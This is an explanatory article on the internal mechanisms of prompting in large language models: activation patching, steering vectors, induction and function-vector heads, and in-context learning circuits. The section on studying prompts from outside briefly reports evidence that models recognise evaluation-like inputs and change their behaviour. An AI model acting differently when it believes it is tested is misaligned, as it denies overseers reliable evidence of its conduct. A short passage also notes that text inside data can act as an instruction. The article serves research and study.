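# How prompts steer large language models internally, and whether images, sound and other non-text inputs can serve as prompts

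## What a prompt is and how its effects inside a model are measured

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and returns probabilities for what comes next. Those probabilities depend on the input and on the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. People who want a translation, a summary or a reply in plain English rarely change the weights. They change the input instead, and the part that steers the model toward what they want is called the prompt. Prompting became the normal way to use these models after researchers at OpenAI found in 2020 that GPT-3 could perform many tasks from a short description or a few examples. A prompt doesn't change the weights, so it affects the output through the numbers the model computes while processing it.

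### From a prompt to a prediction

A competent model continues the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". Such a model is very probably a transformer, the design behind most current language models. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) lists GPT-2, GPT-3 and Google's Gemini as documented transformers, and says Anthropic's published research implies that Claude is one too. OpenAI had not disclosed the architecture of GPT-4 or GPT-5.

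A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, uses four tokens for "Colosseum". Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary, and a lookup table turns that number into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of values. At this stage, "city" has the same vector in every sentence.

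The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Every token position has a running vector, the residual stream, and each layer adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update as follows, leaving out a rescaling step:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, Attn is attention and MLP is a feed-forward network. The vector at one layer and one position is called an activation. Every update is an addition, so the final vector equals the starting vector plus everything the layers added. It therefore makes sense to ask what one component contributed.

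The feed-forward network handles each position separately. Attention is the only operation that makes one token's vector depend on another's, as *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) notes. Each layer has many attention heads. A head multiplies the vector at each position by three weight matrices to get a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$, and then mixes the values according to how well query and key match:

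$$A_{t,s} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{r \le t}\exp(q_t \cdot k_r/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad \mathrm{output}_t = W_O\sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}\,v_s$$

where $d$ is the length of a key and $W_O$ is another weight matrix. The sums stop at $t$, so a position can draw on itself and on earlier positions but never on later ones. Nothing that follows "Colosseum" can alter the activations there, while the vector at the final "of" can take in both the landmark and the word "city". After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector at "of" into a score, or logit, for every entry in the vocabulary, and a normalising step turns the scores into probabilities. The system picks a token, presumably "Rome", appends it and runs the model again.

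That second run reuses work from the first. During the first pass, the system stores the keys and values of every prompt token in the key-value cache. Each later step computes vectors only for the newest token and matches its queries against the stored keys. The model no longer needs the words of the prompt, so deleting them and keeping the cache would produce the same continuation. *Cartridges* (2025) accordingly treats the cache a model builds from a long document as a representation of that document.

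A prompt can affect a reply in only two ways. The model computes the first new token from the vector at the prompt's last position, and the keys and values at all the prompt's positions remain available to later tokens. The model does not store the task anywhere else. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes the residual stream more generally as the only channel through which components communicate across layers and positions. Explaining prompting therefore requires identifying which activations a prompt leaves behind and how later computation uses them.

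### What counts as a prompt

Usage of the word varies a good deal. Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues (2024), in *The Prompt Report*, a survey of prompting techniques, count any input that serves to guide a generative model's output, whether text, image or sound. The GPT-3 paper was much narrower: in "Translate English to French: llama", only "llama" was the prompt and the rest was the "task description". (An appendix to the survey attributes roughly the reverse usage to the same paper, so the confusion runs deep.)

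For explaining how prompts work, a definition by function is more useful than the broad one, which takes in the whole input. A prompt is the part of the input that sets what the model does with the rest, and the rest is content. *Survey of User Interface Design and Interaction Techniques in Generative AI Applications* (2024) makes nearly the same distinction for software. In an audio editor, the request to cut a sound file to one minute is the prompt, and the file is what the prompt acts upon. In the Colosseum sentence, swapping the landmark changes which city the model names, so the landmark is content. Swapping "city" for "country" changes what kind of thing the model names, so the words after the landmark act as a prompt.

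Schulhoff and colleagues reproduce a formula that keeps the two apart on paper:

$$p(A \mid T, Q) = \prod_{i} p(a_i \mid T, Q, a_{1:i-1})$$

$T$ is the prompt, $Q$ the question, and $A$ the answer with tokens $a_i$. With $T$ fixed and $Q$ varying, the model computes a recognisable mapping, such as English to French. But the formula conditions on both $T$ and $Q$ without distinguishing their roles, and an ordinary transformer also treats them alike. According to *ASIDE* (2025), ordinary fine-tuning of a standard architecture does not enforce any separation between instructions and data. The paper proposes rotating the vectors of data tokens so that instructions and data enter the model in different forms. Without such a measure, the boundary between them depends on how the model behaves, and a sentence in a document to be translated can act as an instruction.

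Steering a model means shifting its output distribution in a particular direction without changing its weights. *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (2024) measures how far a prompt moves a model's behaviour profile from its baseline, the profile without the prompt, so telling an already formal model to be formal steers it very little.

These definitions should also cover inputs that are not typed text. The test is to swap one part of the input while holding everything else constant, and see whether only the answer changes or the task and the manner of the response also change.

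- **A photo of a dog with the question "What breed is this?"** Another dog gets another breed, and the task stays put. The photo is content, however much it affects the output. A model that answers correctly has shown that it can see dogs, which is no evidence that images can prompt it.
- **A photographed note saying "answer in French", sent with a typed question.** If the note said "German", the language of the reply should change, so the note is an instruction. With the typed request "transcribe this", the very same photo would be content. And since the picture delivers written words, success might show only that the model can read.
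- **Three labelled pictures followed by an unlabelled one.** The labelled pictures are demonstrations and the last picture is content. Schulhoff and colleagues give a text equivalent, "Night: Noche" followed by "Morning:", in which the request to translate stays implicit. If the labels are arbitrary letters, the rule has to come from what the pictures show, which makes this a better test of images as prompts than the note.
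- **An angry tone of voice in a spoken question about a late parcel.** The words carry the request. If the same words in a calm voice get a less apologetic reply, the tone has steered the manner of answering. It is a cue to style, and a borderline prompt, since the speaker may not have intended it to guide anything. Asked "How do I sound?", the model should treat the tone as content.

If the photographed note works, it could match the typed instruction "answer in French" in three ways. The two inputs could have an *equal effect on behaviour*, raising the probability of a French reply by the same amount over many questions. They could produce the *same internal task representation*, an activation that encodes "reply in French" in the same form, so that the activation from the photo run would still produce French replies when inserted into a text run. Researchers call a compact activation of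 this kind a task vector. The two inputs could also rely on the *same components*, with the same attention heads and feed-forward layers building that representation and acting on it.

Each of these kinds of sameness needs its own experiment, because none guarantees the others. Barez and colleagues point out that two models may produce the same outputs from the same inputs through radically different computations. Similarly, one model can give the same output for two inputs but compute it differently for each. Different heads can produce the same vector in the residual stream, because the stream holds only the sum of what is written to it. The same head can also write different vectors for different inputs, as a head that copies information does. Finally, both inputs can share a representation that is weaker for the photo, so that the model behaves differently even though the encoding matches.

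### Reading activations and changing them

Back to the Colosseum, with a narrower question: where does the model keep track of whether to name a city or a country?

Probing tests whether information can be read from a model's activations. A researcher runs a few hundred landmark sentences, half ending in "the city of" and half in "the country of", records the activation at the final "of" in some middle layer, and trains a small classifier to tell the two halves apart. High accuracy shows that the distinction can be decoded there. That would be unsurprising, because the word "city" or "country" is only one token earlier and any attention head that attends to the previous token will copy it forward. But *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) states that accurate probes give no evidence that the model uses the information for its predictions.

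A probe can mislead by detecting information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. It may also pick up a correlated property or, if it is powerful enough, learn the task itself. Researchers check for this last problem by training the same probe on random labels and measuring how much of the accuracy remains. A failed probe does not show that a property is absent, because the property may be present in a form that a simple probe cannot extract. Some information that probes can read does not reach the output. *What do your logits know?* (2026) cites work in which probes recovered the correct answer from models that had given a wrong one.

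Ablation removes something and looks for damage. The crude version overwrites an activation with zeros. A gentler one uses the average activation over a dataset, and *amnesic probing*, which Barez and colleagues describe, deletes only the direction $w$ that a probe has found:

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

If deleting information makes the model stop distinguishing cities from countries but leaves its other abilities intact, that information mattered for the distinction. Plain ablation is too imprecise to test this well, because the same activation also encodes that the sentence is English and that it concerns a place, and losing any of this information could lead to a wrong answer. If ablation does no damage, that is only weak evidence that the information was unused, because other parts of the network can compensate. *How to use and interpret activation patching*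 (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes backup heads that become active when the usual head is disabled, and cites a result in which compensation replaced about 70% of the lost contribution.

Activation patching avoids much of this bluntness by replacing an activation with one from a different run. The researcher runs a source prompt and saves its activations, then runs a destination prompt with one of them inserted and measures how much the output changes. The difference between the prompts determines what the experiment isolates. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, patching from "The Louvre is in" into "The Colosseum is in" traces the landmark. Patching from an Italian version of the sentence traces the language, and patching between "the city of" and "the country of" traces which attribute the model recalls. The last contrast is the most useful here because it varies the prompt while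 keeping the content the same.

Lincroft and colleagues report a landmark patch of this kind on an open-weight model, and it shows that decoding an activation may not reveal its effect. They decoded the layer-20 activation at "Tower", in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, with the logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion to tokens at an intermediate layer. "France" ranked first and "Paris" third. They then inserted that activation into the Colosseum prompt at the same layer, and the model's prediction in the context of "the city of" changed from "Rome" to "Paris". Someone who had only decoded the activation would have said it represented France.

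A common score for such experiments is the fraction of the gap that the patch closes:

$$\mathrm{recovery} = \frac{M(\text{patched}) - M(\text{destination})}{M(\text{source}) - M(\text{destination})}$$

with $M$ the logit of "Paris" minus that of "Rome", say. Zero means no effect and one means full transfer, though real values can fall outside that range.

The direction of a patch determines what it tests. Inserting an activation from a run that shows the behaviour into one that does not tests whether the activation is *sufficient* to restore the behaviour. The opposite insertion tests whether the original activation was *necessary*. If the behaviour requires two heads, restoring either one alone does nothing, but breaking either one ruins the answer. If either head is enough by itself, restoring one recovers the answer, but breaking only one has no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda point out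 that a patched activation already reflects all the computation upstream of it. A vector patched in late enough at the final position may therefore contain only the answer, such as "Paris", rather than a representation of the task, which bears on later claims about task representations.

Steering with a vector goes a step further and adds a direction that need not come from any single run. For the example, it could be the average activation over many "city" sentences minus the average over matching "country" sentences:

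$$v = \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{city}] - \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{country}], \qquad \tilde h = h + \alpha v$$

Adding $v$ to a "country" sentence should push the answer from "Italy" towards "Rome". *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) measures success as the slope of a line relating the strength of the addition to the logit difference between the wanted and unwanted completions. The right strength is hard to predict. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026), the range between too weak and too strong differed between concepts, and one method needed strengths more than 20 times smaller on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct than on the other two models tested.

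Successful steering shows that the direction *can* produce the behaviour, but not that the ordinary prompt produces it through that direction. Barez and colleagues make this point about refusal, where adding a single direction can make a model turn down requests, but other structures that matter to refusal may remain unfound.

None of these experiments is strong evidence on its own. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls for four results together: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement for the proposed mechanism preserves it, and the effect carries over to examples not used to find it. Few explanations fully meet this standard. Barez and colleagues estimate that an identified set of components typically explains 60 to 80 percent of the variance in behaviour. Strictly, any patching result also holds only for the kinds of prompt the researchers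 tried.

### Studying prompts from the outside

Given these difficulties, one might prefer to study only prompts and outputs. Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, argue that this is a science in its own right and that researchers have wrongly looked down on it. They distinguish *prompt engineering*, which searches for wording that raises a score, from *prompt science*, which varies prompts systematically to find and test regularities. For example, an experiment can refute the claim that adding "let's think step by step" improves accuracy on mathematics benchmarks. Changing a prompt is also a causal intervention, like patching, but it acts on the model's input rather than its internal activations.

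Holtzman and Tan's best argument is that people discovered few-shot learning and step-by-step reasoning by prompting, and explanations came later, if at all. Work on induction heads, a well-known mechanism for continuing repeated patterns, followed observations that transformers copy from their input. Prompting also works on models of any size, including those whose owners give outsiders no access to activations. Some people complain that prompts are brittle. Holtzman and Tan reply that brittleness is data, because if a misplaced comma changes the answer, the comma carried information for the model that people had not noticed. That seems right, and it means that brittleness, though a nuisance for engineers, can suggest hypotheses.

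They are wrong to claim, in support of this, that language models do not suffer from observer effects and that the same subject can therefore go through any number of experiments undisturbed. Resetting a model between trials does give it a clean start, but Barez and colleagues review evidence that models can recognise evaluation-like inputs and adjust their behaviour. The prompt that poses the experimental question can thus also reveal that there is an experiment, and a reset model will respond to that just as it did before.

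Holtzman and Tan present prompting as a complement to work on a model's interior. They borrow the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis: what a system computes and why, by what procedure, and in what physical form. Prompting is strongest on the first level and interpretability on the third, and both contribute to the second. Behavioural tests can show whether the photographed note and the typed instruction have an equal effect. They can also make a shared representation more or less plausible, for example by checking whether the two fail on the same questions, but they cannot locate that representation or identify which components built it.

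One of Holtzman and Tan's own examples shows this limit. McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-4 could decode messages whose letters had been shifted along the alphabet by 1, 3 or 13 places, the shifts that are common on the internet, but did far worse with other shifts. This is convincing evidence that the difference comes from the training data, but the scores don't show what the number in the prompt does inside the model. It might select one of several separately learned tables, or set a parameter in a general procedure that works poorly for rare values. Researchers could start to distinguish these possibilities by disabling the components that matter for a shift of 3 and checking whether a shift of 13 still works.

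## How a model picks up a task from examples in the prompt

A prompt can consist only of worked examples. Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a capable model continues with "Yellow", although no instruction mentions colours. Researchers call these examples demonstrations, and they call the ability to pick up a task from them in-context learning.

Some attention heads must carry information from the demonstrations to the last arrow, where the model computes its answer. Researchers have found heads that copy a particular earlier token and heads that deliver a compact description of the task.

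### Copying what came next

Induction heads complete repeated sequences. If "sat" followed "cat" earlier in a text and "cat" has just appeared again, an induction head raises the probability of "sat". It depends on another head in an earlier layer:

1. The earlier head attends from every token to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward. The vector at "sat" now also records that "cat" came just before.
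2. At the second "cat", the induction head's query matches that record, so the head attends to "sat" and not to the first "cat".
3. The induction head copies "sat" to the current position, which raises its logit.

A single layer cannot do this, because "sat" and the second "cat" have nothing in common until step 1. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny two-layer transformer on lists of items and labels, and it learned the same steps. Its first layer linked every label to the item before it, and its second layer found the label whose item matched the query. For a simplified version of the model, they proved that training could move the weights in only 19 directions. Three of these directions were enough to form an induction head.

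A list of items and labels is a set of demonstrations, so induction heads might also explain in-context learning more generally. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed that they might account for most of it in models of any size. This required "fuzzy" induction heads, which match similar tokens as well as identical ones. The researchers followed 34 transformers through training and ablated heads more than 50,000 times. Induction heads formed early in training, just as in-context learning improved sharply, and architectural changes that shifted one also shifted the other.

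"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" rates its evidence separately for three kinds of model. The evidence is strong and causal for small models made only of attention layers, where removing induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning. For small models that also have feed-forward layers, the paper reports strong causal evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, but only medium evidence that they account for most of it. For large models, the evidence that they account for most of it is correlational. The paper measures in-context learning as the difference between a model's prediction error at the 500th token of a text and at the 50th, which is not the same as accuracy on a task with demonstrations.

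### A task in a single vector

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tested the other idea, that the model condenses the demonstrations $S$ into a vector and then applies this vector to the query $x$:

$$T([S, x]) = f(x;\ \mathcal{A}(S))$$

$T$ is the whole model, $\mathcal{A}$ the part that condenses the demonstrations, and $f$ the part that applies the result. In a normal run, $\mathcal{A}$ and $f$ are hard to separate because the activation at the last arrow depends on both the demonstrations and the query. Hendel and colleagues therefore extracted the vector with a dummy query. They ran "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →" and saved the activation at the last arrow in a middle layer. They then inserted it at the same layer into a run whose entire input was "Corn →", so the inserted vector was the only source of information about the task.

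The dummy query also makes it unlikely that the vector merely contains the answer, because a vector the model computed for plums should not contain the colour of corn.

The experiments covered 18 simple tasks, such as naming capitals, translating words and giving antonyms, in seven open models from the LLaMA, GPT-J and Pythia families with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. The patched runs kept roughly 80 to 90% of the accuracy that the models reached with demonstrations. Without the patch, accuracy was 10 to 20%. In a harder test on LLaMA models, the demonstrations stayed in the prompt but showed a different task from the one the vector encoded. When the demonstrations showed "give the next letter" and the vector encoded "capitalise", the output matched the vector's task 77% of the time.

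In the same month, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, worked out which heads deliver such a vector. For each attention head $a$, they averaged its output at the last token over many prompts that demonstrated task $t$, which gave $\bar a^t$. They then took a prompt $\tilde p$ with shuffled labels, so that its examples no longer showed the task, and replaced the output of one head with its average. The score of the head was the resulting rise in the probability of the correct answer $y$:

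$$\mathrm{CIE}(a) = f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a^{t})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

CIE stands for causal indirect effect. Todd and colleagues averaged it over tasks and prompts, kept the set $\mathcal{H}$ of heads with the highest scores (10 heads in GPT-J, 100 in Llama 2 70B), and added up their average outputs:

$$v_t = \sum_{a \in \mathcal{H}} \bar a^{t}$$

The sum $v_t$ is the function vector for the task. Adding it to the residual stream about a third of the way through the network made models perform the task on a query with no demonstrations. Over six tasks, average accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama 2 70B. These figures cover only queries that the model answered correctly when it had ten demonstrations. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J completed "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means" with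 the antonym of x 0.3% of the time without the antonym vector and 67.7% of the time with it.

Adding the vector in late layers had much less effect. This suggests that a function vector triggers a computation in the layers that follow rather than supplying the answer itself, somewhat as a program can call a function by its name. It is less clear how the demonstrations combine to form the vector. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that the vector is a linear combination of the demonstrations.

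In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) examined whether a model needs the heads that supplied an inserted vector, since the insertion alone doesn't show this. They scored every head in 12 models, from 70 million to 7 billion parameters, as an induction head and as a function-vector head. The top 2% on each score barely overlapped, and in seven models they shared no heads. The scores were still correlated, and function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

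That correlation had probably misled earlier researchers. Ablating induction heads reduced accuracy on tasks with demonstrations, but when Yin and Steinhardt spared the induction heads that were also function-vector heads, accuracy in models above 1 billion parameters fell no more than when they ablated random heads. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy sharply. On the measure that Olsson and colleagues had used, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters. Much of the apparent contradiction therefore arose because two groups used the same name for different abilities.

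The comparison somewhat favors function-vector heads, because the two scores measure different things. A head gets a high function-vector score if it helps restore correct answers on tasks with demonstrations, so removing it is likely to harm such tasks, although Yin and Steinhardt did use separate tasks for selection and testing. A head gets a high induction score for its attention pattern on repeated sequences of random tokens. That test could easily miss a head that matches by meaning, which is the kind the "fuzzy" version of the 2022 hypothesis requires.

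In the seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started out as induction heads, but no head changed from a function-vector head to an induction head.

### A circuit for arbitrary labels

The models had already learned most of the tasks above in training, so a vector that points to the right task could be enough. Arbitrary labels are harder, because the model did not learn in training what they stand for in this prompt. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traces how three base models, which are not trained to follow instructions, handle such labels: Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B.

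One example is a prompt of about a dozen lines, where each line except the last has a sentence, an arrow and a label. A complaint about cold soup and a rude waiter has the label "bar", and praise for an evening with old friends has the label "foo". The last line is "I would not go back to that place ->", and the model answers "bar".

In Gao and Gao's account, the label tokens serve as a small lookup table. In the middle layers, about twenty *writer* heads attend from each label back to its sentence and add the sentence's class, here pleasant or unpleasant, to the vector at the label. That vector then holds the class as a key and the label's identity as a value. At the final arrow, about ninety *reader* heads in the upper layers compare the class of the new sentence with the stored keys and copy the labels whose keys match. An earlier signal, the *gate*, determines whether the readers retrieve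 anything. About two dozen *brake* heads make the model less likely to output whichever label came last.

Gao and Gao tested each step by patching between pairs of prompts that differed in only one part. They measured the margin, the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label, in nats. At a margin of 2 nats, the model gives the correct label about seven times the probability of the other. The numbers below are for Qwen3-4B unless stated otherwise.

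Swapping "foo" and "bar" throughout the demonstrations, which reverses the correct answer, moved the margin by −7.18 nats. Patching the attention keys and values at the label tokens in every layer reproduces this change exactly, but it would do so in any transformer, even an untrained one, because the prompts differ only at those tokens. A more informative test patched only the values at the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 of 36, and this reproduced 86% of the effect. In the eight readers with the sharpest attention, patching the values moved the margin by −2.16 nats, while patching the keys moved it by 0.56 nats in the opposite direction.

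The second experiment kept the labels but replaced one sentence with one of the other class, so that "foo" now followed a complaint. This moved the margin by −2.87 nats, and patching what the label tokens held in layers 21 to 29 accounted for −2.35 of that. In the eight sharpest readers, the effect now came through the keys (−0.55) and not the values (+0.10). As a control, Gao and Gao swapped in a different sentence of the same class and length. The margin moved by only 0.08, and no patch from that prompt moved it by more than 0.06. Of the information a label token stores about its sentence, only the class seems to affect the answer.

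Removing twenty reader heads together worsened the model's prediction of the answer by 0.74 nats, while removing twenty random heads from the same layers did not worsen it. Removing any single reader worsened it by at most 0.09 nats. The work is spread across many heads partly because each can contribute at most 0.2 nats directly to the answer. That limit cannot be the whole reason, because amplifying three readers did not make up for removing the other seventeen.

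How strongly a reader attends to the matching labels follows from the softmax in attention:

$$m = \frac{n\,e^{L}}{n\,e^{L} + (N-n) + r + e^{L_0}}$$

Here $m$ is the share of attention on matching labels, $n$ is the number of matching labels out of $N$, $L$ is the score of a match relative to a non-match, and $r$ covers the remaining text. $L_0$ is the score of the first position in the prompt, which serves as an attention sink, where heads put attention they don't use elsewhere. The formula is trivial as algebra, but the empirical claim is that constants fitted once for each head keep working when the prompt changes. With these constants, the formula fitted 127 of 140 heads to within 0.1 and predicted the share of attention fairly well on prompts with one demonstration per class, with a median error of 0.07. It failed on prompts with eighteen demonstrations, where the median error was 0.15,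 about twice the limit Gao and Gao had set in advance.

Whether the model retrieves the right label depends on whether any label in the prompt has repeated. It retrieved the right label on about 20% of prompts with one demonstration per class, 60 to 80% with two, and 96% with six. Sixteen heads in the early layers detect repeats, and later heads combine this information into one direction at the final arrow. Projections onto that direction were about +18 for prompts with repeated labels and −21 for prompts without. Ablating the sixteen heads reduced the +18 to about zero, while ablating sixteen random heads changed it by at most 0.7. Adding the direction to a prompt without repeats lowered the attention sink's score relative to matching labels by 1.75 to 3.65 nats in three strong reader heads, so they attended more to the labels.

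This is the least complete part of the account. Half of the difference between the two kinds of prompt comes from another source. When Gao and Gao removed the gate direction from the queries of twenty readers, its effect on the answer fell by only a quarter to a third.

The researchers have a plausible explanation of why a gate exists. They trained tiny transformers, with 3.4 million parameters, on a synthetic version of the task. When the training scheme made looking up a label that had appeared only once give the wrong answer, a gate formed in all four training runs that succeeded. No gate formed without that penalty.

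The readers favour recent labels. Removing 24 brake heads nearly tripled the margin, raising it by 1.39 nats compared with 0.22 for removing random heads, but left the model biased towards the last label in the prompt. The brake heads somewhat reduce the model's confidence and make its answer depend less on the order of the demonstrations.

To test whether the named parts were enough, Gao and Gao replaced the output of every other head at the final arrow with its average over similar prompts, or with its output on another such prompt. Keeping 79 heads preserved about 60% of the margin, and keeping 189 of the model's 1,152 heads made the margin larger than in the intact model. Random sets of the same size did far worse. But when the replacement values came from ordinary text, the named heads preserved none of the margin and did no better than random ones, so the result depends on the choice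 of replacement values. The test also left the label tokens untouched, so it covers the lookup but not the writing of the table.

The main parts recurred in the other two models with some differences. Llama's gate is much weaker. When no label had repeated, Llama still produced one of the labels on 67% of prompts, compared with 10% for Qwen. The experiments used only short sentences, two classes, at most twelve demonstrations and no instructions. Cho, Kato and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, give some reason to expect a similar process in larger models. In Llama 3 and Falcon models of up to 70 billion parameters, they found a similar but coarser sequence, in which the model encodes each text, merges the encoding into the label token, and copies from the labels whose texts resemble the query. The merging heads attended in nearly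 the same way when the label was wrong.

The circuit also helps explain the earlier findings. Gao and Gao describe the reader heads as induction heads that match on a class instead of an exact token, which is close to what Olsson and colleagues had guessed. If that is right, ablating heads that repeat literal sequences would be a weak test of whether this broader mechanism matters.

The link to task vectors is less clear. Two heads just before the main reader layers write the class of the query sentence at the final arrow, and Gao and Gao call this code the same kind of object as a function vector. That comparison seems weak, because the code changes with the query and a function vector is meant to stay the same. Models probably use both methods. A compact vector can select a task the model has already learned, but when the labels are arbitrary, the mapping stays spread over the label tokens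 and the model looks up the part it needs.

### Do examples teach a task or only identify it?

This distinction underlies a debate that began when Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the labels in demonstrations with random ones, so that a glowing film review might be labelled "negative". They tested six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, including GPT-3, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Performance fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points, far less than expected if the demonstrations taught the models the mapping from inputs to labels.

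Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences lowered them by 3 to 16 points in most setups, and replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points under the standard way of scoring answers. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations help mainly by showing which labels are possible, what the inputs look like and how the text is laid out. On this view, the model can already judge a film review, and the demonstrations only indicate that it should do so.

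Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) named the two possibilities in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*. *Task recognition* means identifying a familiar task from the demonstrations, even without correct labels, and applying what the model learned about it in training. *Task learning* means picking up a new mapping from inputs to labels. In GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models, recognition alone gave respectable results but did not improve with larger models or more demonstrations, while task learning improved with both. If this pattern holds, an experiment on fairly small models with few demonstrations will mostly detect recognition.

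Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) made this case directly against Min and colleagues in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*. They repeated the random-label test on LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon models with up to 70 billion parameters, and measured the probability of the correct label as well as accuracy. Where the demonstrations helped in the first place, random labels almost always lowered that probability, and the drop grew as they added examples. Min and colleagues had mostly used 16 examples and scored only the final choice, which can stay correct even when the model becomes much less sure of it.

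Kossen and colleagues also built a task that no model could have seen in training. Given a private message between two of the paper's authors, the model had to identify which of them wrote it. LLaMA-2 models did better than chance and improved with more examples. This is hard to explain by task recognition alone, because a model that learned about authorship identification in training still wouldn't have learned how these two people write to each other.

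Flipped labels are a stronger test than random ones because they contradict what the model already knows. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), researchers at Google swapped all the positive and negative labels in the demonstrations but scored answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the demonstrations should score well below 50%. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. GPT-3 models fell no further than about chance, and small models hardly changed. When the labels were replaced with "foo" and "bar", small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. The researchers concluded that the ability to override prior knowledge emerges with scale.

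Versions of Google's PaLM models tuned to follow instructions were better than the original models at using arbitrary labels, but worse at following flipped ones. Even when every label in the examples was flipped, the tuned models' accuracy did not fall below chance, as it would have if they had followed the flipped labels.

Gao and Gao put both influences on one scale. They gave the model the same demonstrations twice, once with meaningful labels such as "animal" and "food" and once with those labels exchanged. With $M$ as the margin in favour of the label that the demonstrations imply, they calculated

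$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(M_{\text{natural}} + M_{\text{flipped}}), \qquad P = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(M_{\text{natural}} - M_{\text{flipped}})$$

$R$ is the part of the margin that follows the demonstrations, and $P$ is the part that follows the meaning of the label words. They did this for four sizes of Qwen3 base model:

| Parameters | Natural labels (nats) | Flipped labels (nats) | R | P | P/R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
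| 0.6 billion | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.03 |
| 1.7 billion | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 | 0.92 |
| 4 billion | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 | 0.88 |
| 8 billion | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 | 0.73 |

In the smallest model, the two parts cancel when the labels are flipped. In the largest, the demonstrations outweigh the meaning of the label words. Every size has readers, brakes and a working gate, so within this family the change with scale comes from a shift in balance rather than a new component. Heads that suppress the meaning of the label words also grow stronger with size, in step with the flipped-label margin. In an instruction-tuned version of the 4-billion-parameter model, both parts were about 2.5 times larger, in nearly the same ratio (0.92 against 0.88). This doesn't obviously match the Google result, in which tuning shifted the balance towards meaning, but it comes from only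 one model.

The split also suggests why random labels reduced accuracy so little. If random labels reduce $R$ to about zero and leave $P$ at around 2.5 nats, the model still favours the correct label by about 12 to 1. The top label stays the same while its probability falls, as Kossen and colleagues found. Gao and Gao did not run this test, so this explanation is an inference from their numbers.

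When labels are arbitrary, demonstrations do give the model a mapping it didn't have before, and changing one stored key in the circuit changes the answer as that mapping predicts. Min and colleagues were right that recognition can account for much of the performance on familiar tasks, but wrong to suggest that models do not learn new tasks from their input. With meaningful labels, recognition and learning happen at once and their effects add up. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found that the two abilities compete during training, and that stronger competition goes with worse in-context learning.

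The circuit learns only in a loose sense, though. It ties a new label to a class that the model can already represent, and Gao and Gao found no step that resembles fitting a rule or adjusting weights. When the classes depended on the third letter of a word, on whether a count was odd or even, or on rules about digits, the models never picked up the task, however many demonstrations they had. None of these classes was linearly readable from the activation at the arrow. On the odd-or-even task, writing the missing class into the activations by hand raised accuracy from 50% to 71%, so the rest of the circuit could use the class once it was present.

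It is still uncertain whether larger models extract something more like a rule. In *Beyond Prediction*, Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) tested four instruction-tuned models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. They gave the models 100 or 200 examples that followed a hidden rule about several attributes, each of them low, medium or high. The examples were enough to identify the rule uniquely. The models often labelled new cases accurately but stated the rule badly, typically by including irrelevant attributes. This could happen if a model compares each case with stored examples, or if it represents the rule internally but is poor at putting it into words. Consistent with the second explanation, Liu and colleagues found that extra training made models much better at stating rules without reducing their accuracy on new cases.

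## What instructions and system prompts change inside a model

A list of countries with their capitals and the instruction "name the capital of this country" should both lead a model from "Egypt" to "Cairo". When a prompt uses demonstrations, like the list, researchers have found compact vectors that carry information about the task to the point where the model answers. An instruction might produce the same vector through different steps, or it might lead to the same answer without that vector.

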